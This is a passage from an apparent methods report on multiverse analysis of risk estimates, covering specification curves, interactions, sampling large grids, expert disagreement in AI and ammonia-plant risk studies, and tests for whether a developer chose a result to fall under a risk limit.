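Clusters within a row of marks suggest that the choice affects the result. All of the 22 lowest results come from treating the steps as independent, and none of the 47 highest do, so the row for independence has a dense block on the left and nothing on the right. The marks for the number of scenarios are much more scattered. A result with six scenarios is fifth from the bottom, and one with a single scenario is 74th. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies the same test to a published study. One technical setting mattered little, since its marks had almost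 the same distribution under both values, but the choice of how to model time strongly influenced the outcome.

Comparing two results that differ in only one choice shows the effect of that choice. Positions 21 and 71 differ only in how the steps relate, and the second result is 240 times the first. Results that are close together on the curve can also come from very different specifications. The value 0.0048 appears twice, once with one scenario, a skilled tenth and nothing subtracted, and once with three scenarios, linked pairs and a baseline without AI. If a developer reported only "0.0048 events a year", readers could not tell which of these specifications it had used.

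### Converting events into a probability

If the limit is a probability, the analyst has to convert each result with the formula 1 − e^(−f), where f is events per year, before comparing the two. The median of 0.0023 events a year hardly changes, becoming a 0.23% chance of at least one event. The highest result, 0.33 events a year, becomes a chance of only 28%, because the expected number counts every event in years with two or more. Over three years, the same specification gives 0.98 expected events and a 62% chance of at least one. If the analyst had used the highest expert answer, 10 attempts a year, instead of an average, the top result would have been 1.44 events a year, which can't be a probability because it is above 1.

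If attacks come in waves, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same expected number. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 events a year. The average rate of 1 converts to a 63% chance of at least one event in a year, but converting each rate first and then averaging gives 47%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst should therefore convert each draw before averaging.

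Conversion also compresses the top of the curve, reducing the spread in the example from about 163,000 to about 139,000. The logarithms of the four choices no longer add exactly, so the variance shares are easier to calculate before conversion.

### When choices interact

In the grid, changing the baseline from rival models to nothing multiplies the result by ten, whatever the other choices are. In real risk models, the effect of one choice usually depends on the others. Suppose rival models already give attackers most of the help they need for the best-known scenario, but none for the other five. With rival models as the baseline, the share left is 0.1 for the first scenario and 1 for each of the others. Going from one scenario to six then multiplies the result by 51 under that baseline and by 6 under the other two.

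This is an interaction, because the effect of one choice depends on another. In this version of the grid, the number of scenarios accounts for 13% of the variance instead of 6%, and the baseline for 2% instead of 13%. Another 2% comes from the interaction between the two choices, which a list of separate effects would omit.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure both kinds of effect directly from the results. To find the total effect of a choice, the analyst groups the specifications that differ only in that choice, calculates the variance within each group and averages the variances. To find the main effect, the analyst averages the results for each option, then calculates the variance between those averages. The difference between the total and main effects is the part due to interactions. Dividing each effect by the overall variance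 gives the Sobol' indices used in sensitivity analysis.

Many analysts instead fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, and treat the coefficients as measures of influence. Rewolinski and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example of three choices, each with two options. Switching either of the first two choices always changes the result by 5 percentage points, but the direction depends on which option is selected for the other. Switching the third always changes the result by 4 points in the same direction. A regression without interaction terms gave the first two choices no influence and ranked the third highest. The total effects were 0.000625 for each of the first two and 0.0004 for the third, which correctly ranks the first two above the third.

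The problem also occurs in published data. A regression of this kind explained about 82% of the variance in the fertility multiverse, but only 49% in the hurricane multiverse. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that in a many-analyst sociology study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, the choices the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in results and left 95.2% unexplained. Andrea Saltelli and co-workers later applied Sobol' indices to that study and, according to Rewolinski and colleagues, attributed most of the variation to interactions.

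The choice of scale can also create interactions. In the original 81-specification grid, the separate effects explain all of the variance in the logarithms of the estimates. They explain only 44% of the variance in the estimates themselves, because one extra scenario adds far more events when the probability of success is high. Without logarithms, the number of attempts also overtakes the probability of success as the most influential choice, since the arithmetic mean produces most of the very high results. An analyst should report which scale the shares refer to, because the logarithmic scale shows which choice changes the estimate by the largest factor, while the ordinary scale shows which one changes the expected number of events most.

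Some choices apply only in part of the grid. For example, the strength of the link between steps doesn't matter if experts estimate the whole attack at once. Rewolinski and colleagues recommend measuring the influence of such a choice only where it applies, and stating what proportion of the specifications that covers. Including the other specifications would make the choice look less important than it is. They also treat two choices as one when the first completely determines the second.

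### Uncertainty within each specification

The grid has one number per specification, but a real model usually produces a distribution because the experts give ranges. So the analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation for each specification and draws a vertical bar through each point on the curve to show the spread. Saraceno and Calcagnì point out that the range of the points alone does not show when similar results have very different uncertainty.

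A mortgage study that Liu and colleagues reanalysed with Boba shows why the bars matter. The study examined whether lenders approve female applicants more often, and including or omitting each of eight control variables gave 256 specifications. The estimates formed three clusters, which were explained by whether a specification controlled for marital status and for whether the applicant was black. But the uncertainty of a single specification typically covered more than one cluster, so the pattern was not robust.

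The same comparison is useful for risk estimates. If each bar in the 81-specification grid extended a factor of three above and below its point, the specifications would differ by much more than the uncertainty within each one, so settling the choices would help more than refining the inputs. Better inputs might matter more if each bar extended a factor of 1,000 in both directions.

Three details can distort the chart. If the limit concerns an expected frequency, the point on each bar should be the simulation's mean, because the median of a skewed distribution can be far lower. The simulation should leave out any disagreement the grid already covers. For example, if the grid varies which expert to believe, drawing experts at random within each specification counts their disagreement twice. The analyst should reuse the same random draws across specifications where possible, so that differences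 between the points come from the choices and not from chance.

### Sampling a large grid

The number of specifications grows quickly. Ten choices with three options each make 59,049, and 10,000 Monte Carlo draws for each would require about 590 million calculations. A computer can still do this for a simple product, but perhaps not for a detailed model of an attack. For risk models, the experts' time is often a tighter constraint. An analyst can apply a new pooling rule to existing answers, but has to question the experts again to split the attack into different steps.

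Large grids are also hard to plot. *Visualizing vastness* (Krähmer and Young, 2026) finds that the lower panel of a specification curve becomes unreadable beyond about 200 to 300 results. For the 1,728 hurricane specifications, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest results, the 50 highest and 200 random ones from the rest. Their plot shows every result at the extremes but only 12% of those in between, so the tails look much fuller than they are.

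A purely random sample has the opposite weakness, because it can miss the most extreme results. In a simulated multiverse of 1,024 results that ran from −5 to +10, Krähmer and Young drew 150 at random, and the highest in the sample was +8. A random sample of that size has only about a 2% chance of including both the highest and the lowest result. Krähmer and Young propose a multiverse plot instead, which shows a smoothed distribution of all the results at the top. Below that, it divides the range of results into segments and uses shading to show how common each option is in each segment. The plot can handle millions of specifications, though grouping them hides some detail. Beside it, they print a regression estimate of each choice's influence. This estimate has the weakness that Rewolinski and colleagues describe when choices interact.

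The required sample size depends on what the analyst wants from the sample. In *RobustiPy*, Valdenegro, Yan and colleagues (2026) give e^(−rs) as an upper bound on the chance that a random sample of r specifications entirely misses a group that makes up a share s of the grid. For a 95% chance of including at least one result from the top 1%, the analyst needs about 300 specifications, however large the grid is. For the same chance of including the single highest result, the analyst has to run 95% of the grid.

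An analyst can often find the extremes without running every specification. If the option that raises the result most for each choice is the same whatever the other choices are, combining those options gives the highest result. Combining the options that lower it most gives the lowest. In the 81-specification grid, these two runs are enough to calculate the spread. The shortcut fails if the order of the options depends on other choices, or if the extreme combinations have to be excluded because their options contradict each other.

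Sampling works better for finding out which choices matter. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested three ways of choosing which specifications to run first. Uniform sampling gives every specification the same chance. Round-robin sampling takes each option in turn and draws a random specification that uses it, so rare options appear early. Sketching favours specifications that would have the most influence on a regression. The test ended when the sample ranked the influential choices correctly and gave estimates of their influence close to those from the full grid.

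On average, this took about 20% of the grid. In a real multiverse of 2,977 specifications, round-robin sampling needed 9.7% of them and uniform sampling 16.2%. The advantage of round-robin sampling was greatest when an influential option appeared in few specifications, and it disappeared in some of the other tests, including one where two choices interacted. Because round-robin sampling and sketching draw some specifications too often, a plain average of the sample is biased. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to specifications that were more likely to enter the sample.

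### Software and common errors

A spreadsheet with 81 rows or four nested loops in any programming language can handle the grid in this example. Larger models benefit from specialised software, but much of it is for regression. RobustiPy, a Python library, keeps the type of regression fixed and mainly varies which control variables it includes. Valdenegro and colleagues compare it with five other tools, including specr for the language R and MULTIVRS for the statistics program Stata. Boba and the R package multiverse are probably the most suitable for a risk model, because both let the analyst mark alternatives at any point in a script.

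With Boba, the analyst writes the shared code once and marks where specifications differ. The program then generates a separate script for every valid combination. The original code for the fertility study had five nested loops, and an error in one specification could stop the whole run. The Boba version produces 120 separate scripts, so if one fails, the others still run. Boba can also exclude contradictory combinations and link changes that belong together. A risk model needs such links because a different baseline may change both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and a script that changed only one of them would model an unintended scenario.

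An analyst should test the code before running the full grid. Gu, Jun and Althoff (2023), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*, built a tool that finds a small set of specifications in which every option appears at least once. In seven multiverses, this reduced the number of test runs by more than 98%. The 81-specification grid needs only three runs, one with all the lowest options, one with all the middle ones and one with all the highest. The tool also groups similar error messages and lists the options that the failed specifications share. These runs can miss errors that occur only when two particular options are combined, though Gu and colleagues consider such errors rare.

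Mistakes in a risk model often produce no error message. If one expert's answer is in attempts per decade, the program will treat it as attempts per year and calculate a plausible but wrong result. Checking a few specifications by hand can catch this. The analyst can also change one choice throughout the grid and compare the results. In the example, switching from subtracting the rival-models baseline to subtracting nothing should multiply the result by exactly ten in all 27 pairs. Any other ratio means the code is wrong or contains an interaction the analyst did not intend.

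Missing results are a less obvious problem, because a curve made only of successful runs can be biased. If one of the five experts had answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero, and so would 27 of the 81 results. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and some plotting programs leave such points out, which would remove the lowest results from the curve. Linde and colleagues recommend reporting failed specifications instead of dropping them. In their study of German politicians, one language model failed completely in 36 specifications. Other models could not classify some of the text, and the gaps were larger for some parties than for others.

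Duplicates are also common. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* advises checking whether different options lead to the same data. In the worked example, an analyst might choose whether to include each of the six scenarios, which would give 63 possible lists and 1,701 specifications. Since the scenarios are equally risky, the 63 lists give only six different totals, so at most 162 results would be distinct. The duplicates would make the grid look more thorough than it is.

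### Why the curve is not a probability distribution

An analyst lists the specifications in a specification curve, so Saraceno and Calcagnì do not interpret the number that give a result directly as a probability. Although the curve looks like a cumulative distribution, the true risk is not necessarily most likely to be where the results are most crowded. That would follow only if the specifications were a random sample from a population of models that were each equally likely to be right.

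The crowding may mean little, because a small change to the grid can move the median across the 0.002 limit. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth option for the probability of success, 0.00011, which is almost the same as the 0.0001 for independent steps. The grid grows to 108 specifications and its median falls from 0.0023 to 0.0007. If the analyst instead adds 0.023, which is almost the same as the 0.024 for the skilled tenth, the median rises to 0.0048. Neither option adds information about attackers, and the highest and lowest results stay the same in both cases.

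The 63 lists of scenarios have a similar effect. Twenty of them contain exactly three scenarios and only one contains all six, so the results would cluster around those for three scenarios. This clustering reflects the number of ways to choose three scenarios from six, not how many routes to harm exist.

Equal weights are themselves a choice, and Rewolinski and colleagues allow analysts to give more plausible options more weight. A weighted grid can represent a probability distribution only if the weights are probabilities that someone is prepared to defend. In the example, the developer would have to state how likely the four steps are to be independent. It could ask experts or look for evidence in past attacks. The choice of baseline has no such probability because it depends on what the limit is meant to control.

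## How wide the spread has been when teams estimated the same risk

The 81 results in the worked example covered 5.2 orders of magnitude, but the inputs were invented, and an analyst can get almost any spread from invented inputs. Better evidence comes from cases in which several people or teams estimated the same real risk. In the best-documented case, from the late 1990s, six teams estimated how often eleven accidents would happen at an ammonia plant. Depending on the accident, the highest estimate was between 12 and 25,000 times the lowest. Evidence about AI is much thinner, and most of it covers only some of the choices modellers can make.

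### No published multiverse for an AI catastrophe

Searches of the web and preprints in late 2026 found no published multiverse analysis of a catastrophe estimate for a frontier AI system, although a developer could have run one privately. The closest published work is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how models' scores on safety tests change when they run inside a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, instead of answering a prompt directly. Its main specification curve has 18 specifications, combining three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program could not read. A second, exploratory curve has 384. Both curves measure behaviour on tests, which is one possible input to a risk estimate, but not how often attackers would succeed or how much damage they would do.

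Gao and Xiao used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of management research. Their charts show each result as a multiple of the published one to keep the papers anonymous. A developer could use this format to show the spread of its risk estimates without revealing their actual values, but outsiders could not then compare the results with a risk limit.

The gap may exist partly because the field has few estimates to vary. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes a shortage of methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios and disagreement over the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies assumptions that matter to several pathways to catastrophe, such as how much authority people delegate to AI systems and whether they could contain one that misbehaved. It does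 not rank these assumptions by their effect on total risk, and it recommends comparing the pathways behind two assessments before comparing their final probabilities.

### One ransomware model, two groups of experts

SaferAI's work on cyberattacks includes something close to a controlled comparison. Two groups worked with the same steps and baseline figures to estimate how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the first group, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. A full set of answers required 50 estimates per person, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a second round after a discussion. For the second group, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds.

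The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total risk would be 0.3³, or about 1/37, of the human figure. In the actual results, the human experts expected a larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did at both capability levels, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

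The nine people also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement probably also reflects uncertainty about what an AI system that can solve a very hard exercise could do in a real attack.

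Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always realise how uncertain they should be. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A high correlation means the expert was less confident when further from the group. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

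The simulated experts made some odd estimates, so the tenfold gap is not a reliable measure of how much competent analysts disagree. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks. In two of the eight scenarios that only they estimated, AI at the level of October 2025 appeared to reduce the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to ranges that were too narrow. With the PERT formula, a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 1 and a highest value of 20 give a mean of 4. Lowering the highest value to 4 cuts the mean to 1.3, even though the most likely value is the same.

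However, the comparison held most of the modelling choices fixed. Two separate teams would also have chosen their own steps, baseline data and pooling rule, so their estimates could have differed more. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the models for relative questions, such as which defences to prioritise. That seems right, because a limit could easily lie between two results that differ by a factor of ten.

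### Carlsmith's reviewers

Reviewers of Carlsmith's six-premise argument were much further apart. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked specialists to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers, which first appeared in December 2021, with more added in 2022 and 2023. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares put it above 77%. Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's, a difference of 6.6 orders of magnitude. A third reviewer, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, estimated 3.5%.

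An average difference of a factor of 12.5 on each of the six premises is enough to put two people that far apart. The reviewers also disagreed about the structure. Soares in effect replaced the six premises with three, to which he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Some reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept the decomposition.

In May 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

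| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems cause great damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
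| All six | 5% | 1% |

The totals differ by a factor of five, but the disagreement over the last three premises is larger. The superforecasters' figures for those premises multiply to about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's, while their figures for the first three multiply to twice his. The six superforecaster figures in the table multiply to 0.2%, not to their 1% total, because the median of several people's totals need not equal the product of their median answers.

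The reviewers and forecasters gave these figures before most of today's AI systems existed, but the figures still suggest that people expect too little disagreement. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, which used the survey of 42 forum readers, notes that the competition it was written for treated 7% and 35%, a factor of five apart, as major changes of view.

### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Engineers have tested the same problem more carefully. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Seven experienced teams from consultancies, government bodies, research institutes and a university analysed the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser factory. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, and connections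 for ships, trucks and a pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and saw the answers to each other's questions. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings and weather to keep it anonymous.

Each team first looked for hazards by its own method. The lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. The teams used words such as "catastrophic" and "likely" differently. Six of the seven teams then gave numerical estimates of the yearly frequency of eleven agreed accidents. The seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without estimating how likely those failures were.

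Some of the disagreement came from missing or ambiguous information about the plant. The organisers therefore set common values for inputs such as pipe length and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimated frequency to the lowest, before and after this change.

| Accident | Own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks (scenario 7) | 20,000 | 6 |
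| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe to the factory breaks | 12 | 19 |
| 8-inch supply pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's tank ruptures (scenario 18) | 150 | 3,100 |
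| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects (scenario 17) | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The median ratio fell from about 150 to 44, or from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.6.

The 10-inch pipe had the largest improvement, and the reason is simple. The teams used similar failure rates, of around one break per ten million metres of pipe per year, but applied them to different lengths and hours of use. One team counted 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year:

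100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

One team estimated about one pipe break in 50 million years. Another counted 900 metres of pipe in constant use, assumed twice the failure rate, and estimated about one break in 6,000 years. A third team counted only 10 metres but included damage from external impacts, which accounted for most of its estimate of one break in 2,500 years, the highest of all. When all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe above ground and 8,000 hours of use a year, their estimates ranged from 0.8 to 4.6 breaks per million years.

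Other sources of the spread were harder to remove. The teams used different databases of equipment failures, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. They included different causes of failure. Some counted valves and flanges along with the pipe, and some adjusted the general failure rates for corrosion and vibration while others did not.

### What shared assumptions left unresolved

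Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the shared assumptions reduced the differences to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. In their own figures, however, four of the eleven ratios were still well above 100, and three had grown.

For the truck's unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate of 0.0021 a year. The other five teams' estimates ranged from 0.00000015 to 0.000006 a year, a factor of 40.

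Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic and note that the range would be much narrower without it. The outlier is not necessarily wrong, since a truck can move while it is unloading, and a team that looks only at causes with good data may leave out the most common ones. It is impossible to tell from the range alone whether the one team guessed badly or the other five left something out.

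One team's estimate for the truck's tank rose from 7.4 to 4,700 ruptures per billion years, a factor of more than 600, which moved it from second lowest to highest. The other estimates stayed the same or roughly halved. Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain the increase. Without that team, the ratio after the recalculation would have been 80.

Agreement on individual accidents also did not produce agreement on the total. If we add up each team's frequencies for the eleven accidents, the highest total is about 45 times the lowest before the recalculation and about 380 times the lowest after it. The shorter pipes lowered almost every team's frequencies for pipe accidents, so accidents involving the unloading arms, on which the teams still disagreed, made up more of the total. Two teams left out an accident or two, but neither had the highest or lowest total. An analyst who wants agreement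 on a total should therefore work first on the scenarios that contribute most to it.

The teams agreed much better on which accidents were most likely than on how likely each one was. Four of the six numerical teams initially ranked the ship's unloading arm first, and all six did after the recalculation. Before the recalculation, they also agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was among the least likely accidents. One reason is that some teams were consistently more cautious, and raising every estimate by a similar factor does not change their order. A single team gave the highest initial figure for nine of the eleven accidents.

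The seventh team ranked the accidents in almost the reverse order. It put the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because that accident would require more than three independent failures, and put the truck's arm and tank among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers does not account for their strength. Three independent barriers that each fail half the time will all fail together one time in eight, while a single good barrier might fail one time in a thousand.

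### From frequencies to safety distances

The teams also estimated how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would travel. Authorities use such distances to decide where people may build. For a pressurised tank that ruptured in unfavourable weather, the teams' estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A circle with the larger radius covers 44 times the area of one with the smaller radius.

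For a ruptured ship's tank, the same distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The physics was uncertain, and the teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate after spilling on water ranged from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, much of the difference came from how the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture". Some assumed that the tank would vanish and release everything at once, others that the concrete outer wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof would break.

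Large differences in estimated risk sometimes led to smaller differences in the decision. The teams calculated the zone in which someone who was always present would have at least a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed. Its average radius ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, only about a factor of two. With a limit ten times less strict, the most cautious team's radius would still have been 1,310 metres. A planner can move a boundary by a few hundred metres, but an AI developer that compares one risk estimate with one limit gets only a yes or a no.

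All the teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many victims agreed that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit, although their estimates differed by a factor of 100. The limit would allow accidents affecting ten people once in 100,000 years, and the teams' figures for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 people. The organisers had made agreement easier by inventing a much denser population around the plant than the real one.

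### Other engineering exercises

Before ASSURANCE, a European exercise on chemical hazards, which ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams, also produced very large differences (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, *ASSURANCE*, 2000). The organisers could not analyse the causes in enough detail, so ASSURANCE added common scenarios and case studies.

Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an even earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. A single team's interval may therefore be much too narrow, even if it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation.

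A later exercise on hydrogen shows that teams can disagree even about an exactly specified accident. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues gave nine organisations from seven countries the design of an imaginary hydrogen filling station near a school, shops and housing, and let each use its own method. Only two completed a full assessment that quantified the risk to both individuals and the public, so the overall results were hard to compare.

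Two groups used a risk matrix, a grid that classifies events by likelihood and severity. One placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, while the other placed every event in the green zone and so saw no need for further safety measures. Ham and colleagues found that the two grids had different scales, so an event could be red on one and green on the other even if both groups judged it equally likely and severe.

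The groups also assumed anywhere from a 0 to 85% chance that escaping hydrogen would not ignite. At 85%, only 15% of leaks would cause a fire or explosion, so this assumption alone could change the estimated risk by a factor of almost seven.

The organisers then specified four leaks in detail, including the size of the hole, the pressure and usually the wind. For a leak inside the compressor building, most intermediate results, such as the rate of escape, agreed within a factor of two, but the estimated pressure of an explosion ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60. At 0.3 bar, a blast destroys any building that is not designed to withstand it. Ham and colleagues think the difference probably came from assumptions about the strength of the walls, which the organisers had not specified. Pressure would build up more behind strong walls, because weak ones would give way early and release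 it.

### What carries over to AI

If several teams independently estimated the frequency of one rare AI-enabled disaster, their estimates would probably differ by at least two orders of magnitude, and four would not be surprising. This is a judgement based on the median ratio of about 150 in ASSURANCE, the largest ratios there, and the scarcer data available to AI analysts.

Definitions should matter just as much in AI risk estimates. When Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty, only the definition of the scenario received their top rating. AI risk analysts can remove some disagreement with little effort by stating what counts as an attempt, which losses count as damage and which safeguards are in place. Otherwise, teams may spend months debating a difference that comes from defining the scenario differently, as with a 10-metre and a 900-metre pipe.

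Shared assumptions may help less with AI, though. Staff at the plant could have told the teams how many hours a year a pipe was in use, but nobody can look up how often criminals will attempt a new kind of attack with a new model. If AI analysts all assumed 20 attempts a year, their results would be closer together but no more accurate.

The estimates for the truck's unloading arm are a better guide to AI risk estimates than those for the pipe, because most AI estimates rest largely on the kind of judgement that dominated that one team's result. Murray and colleagues describe how little attackers reveal about their failures and costs, how victims hide incidents to protect their reputations, and how widely published sources differ on the same statistic. They also say that there are no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in risk. The ammonia teams had databases of real equipment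 failures and still differed by large factors in how they used them.

The agreement on ranking is more promising, and it fits Murray and colleagues' advice to use their models for relative questions, but nobody has tested whether independent teams would rank AI scenarios in the same order. The ammonia teams that gave numerical estimates all estimated frequencies from failure data or similar engineering judgements, and the one team that took a different approach ranked the scenarios differently. AI experts who disagree about whether a system could pursue its own goals might also disagree about whether misuse or loss of control is the larger risk.

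The ammonia ratios also apply only to a limited extent, because they describe rare events, for which an estimate can be far too high or far too low. A 5% estimate of the probability of a catastrophe can be too low by a factor of 20 at most, because no probability exceeds 100%. Estimates can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude only if at least one of them is very low, as was the case among Carlsmith's reviewers.

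The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also tends to grow as more teams take part. If the teams' estimates follow a lognormal distribution and six teams typically span two orders of magnitude, twelve would typically span about 2.6. A multiverse analysis will usually have a wider spread than a few teams would produce with the same options, because it includes every extreme combination. If six teams each picked a specification at random from the invented grid, their estimates would typically span about three orders of magnitude, compared with 5.2 for the whole grid.

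The ammonia teams analysed a plant with a known set of tanks and pipes, and all found the main hazards. Carpenter and colleagues regard the inability to list the possible catastrophes as the central limitation of AI risk analysis. Differences between teams' scenario lists could therefore add to the spread in AI risk estimates.

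## Checking whether a reported number was picked to fall under a limit

The ammonia teams' estimates differed by large factors even though none of the teams had a product to release. A developer estimating its own model's risk also has a reason to want a low answer. Readers who see only one published number can't tell how many others the developer tried first, but with the full grid of results they can work out how easily the developer could have found one under the limit.

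### Three tests

The worked example combined three options for each of four choices, giving 81 results that ranged from 0.000002 to 0.33 attacks a year. Suppose the developer's limit is 0.001 attacks a year, or one attack in a thousand years.

The simplest test is the share of results under the limit. In this grid, 31 of the 81 are under it, or 38%, and 25 of those 31 treat the four steps of the attack as independent. An analyst who tries five different specifications at random will miss all 31 with probability

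(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (81 × 80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.08

so the chance of finding at least one result under the limit is about 92%. Someone who knows the model will need fewer tries, because they can see in advance that independent steps give the lowest probability of success.

A second test is to count the fewest choices that must change to move a result across the limit. With three scenarios, the arithmetic mean of the experts' answers, one in ten attackers skilled and a baseline without AI, the result is 3 × 2.262 × 0.024 × 0.8 = 0.13, or 130 times the limit. If the only change is to treat the steps as independent, the result is 3 × 2.262 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00054, about half the limit. Of the 50 results over the limit, 46 need only one change to fall under it, and the other four need two.

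The third test is the rank of the reported number on the specification curve. If the developer reports 0.00054, that number ranks 27th from the bottom, so exactly a third of the results are as low or lower.

All three answers depend on which options are defensible, so settling one factual question can leave the developer much less freedom to pick a number under the limit. If the developer learns that attackers' skill affects every step, it can no longer defend treating the steps as independent. Only 6 of the remaining 54 results are then under the limit, and five random tries find at least one of them 46% of the time. Getting from 0.13 to a result under the limit takes three changes instead of one.

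### Opportunity and intent

The tests measure how easy it would have been to pick a convenient number, but not whether anyone did. The 92% is the chance that a search would succeed if the developer ran one.

An estimate's rank among the specifications is weak evidence of intent. An analyst who picks one of the 81 specifications at random has a 1 in 81 chance of reporting the 27th-lowest estimate. An analyst who tries five at random and reports the lowest has almost exactly the same chance, so that rank doesn't help tell them apart. The fifth-lowest estimate would be about four times as likely to come from the analyst who tried five. But even a very low rank is hard to interpret, because real analysts don't choose specifications at random.

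A low rank can also have a good explanation. The limit might specify a baseline with rival models, which makes each result lower than it would be with either of the other baselines. The developer might also have evidence that the steps depend on unrelated things. And searching for a number under the limit can produce one with an unremarkable rank. For example, a developer whose first result was 0.13 could keep changing options until it got 0.00087, which is just under the limit and 31st on the curve.

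Comparing a developer's successive reports would probably reveal more than any single rank. A reader can apply the specification from the last report to the new model. If that puts the model over the limit and the developer has switched to a specification that puts it under, the developer should explain the change, which new evidence may justify. A developer that always ranks low with the same method is less suspicious than one that changes method when the old one would have put its model over the limit. To establish intent, an investigator would need dated drafts, the code history and internal messages, which a regulator might obtain but an ordinary reader can't.

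### A rare result from an ordinary analysis

A published study can fail the rank test badly without any sign that its authors chose their analysis to get the result. *The Silent Helper*, a study of 685 open-source software projects, found that programmers discuss code less during reviews after a project adopts continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests each change. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* reran the study while varying nine decisions, which produced 3,072 analyses. Only six (0.2%) reproduced every finding. About a third failed to confirm at least one finding, another third gave at least one opposite result, and in the rest at least one statistical model could not run.

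The most influential decision was how long to make each time period (7, 15, 30 or 45 days). Changing only this altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases. Even rounding the numbers differently altered it in about 2%, and many analysts leave rounding to their software.

However, the original researchers' main settings, 24 periods of 30 days, were common in similar studies, and one of those researchers also worked on the reanalysis. The 0.2% figure also makes the findings look more unusual than they were, because an analysis had to match the original on four hypotheses at once. About 20% of analyses matched on each of the two hypotheses about discussion. All six full matches used 45-day periods, not the original 30-day ones, so the rebuilt analysis apparently failed to reproduce the published result even with the original settings. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the rebuilding.

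### AI analysts with instructions to find support

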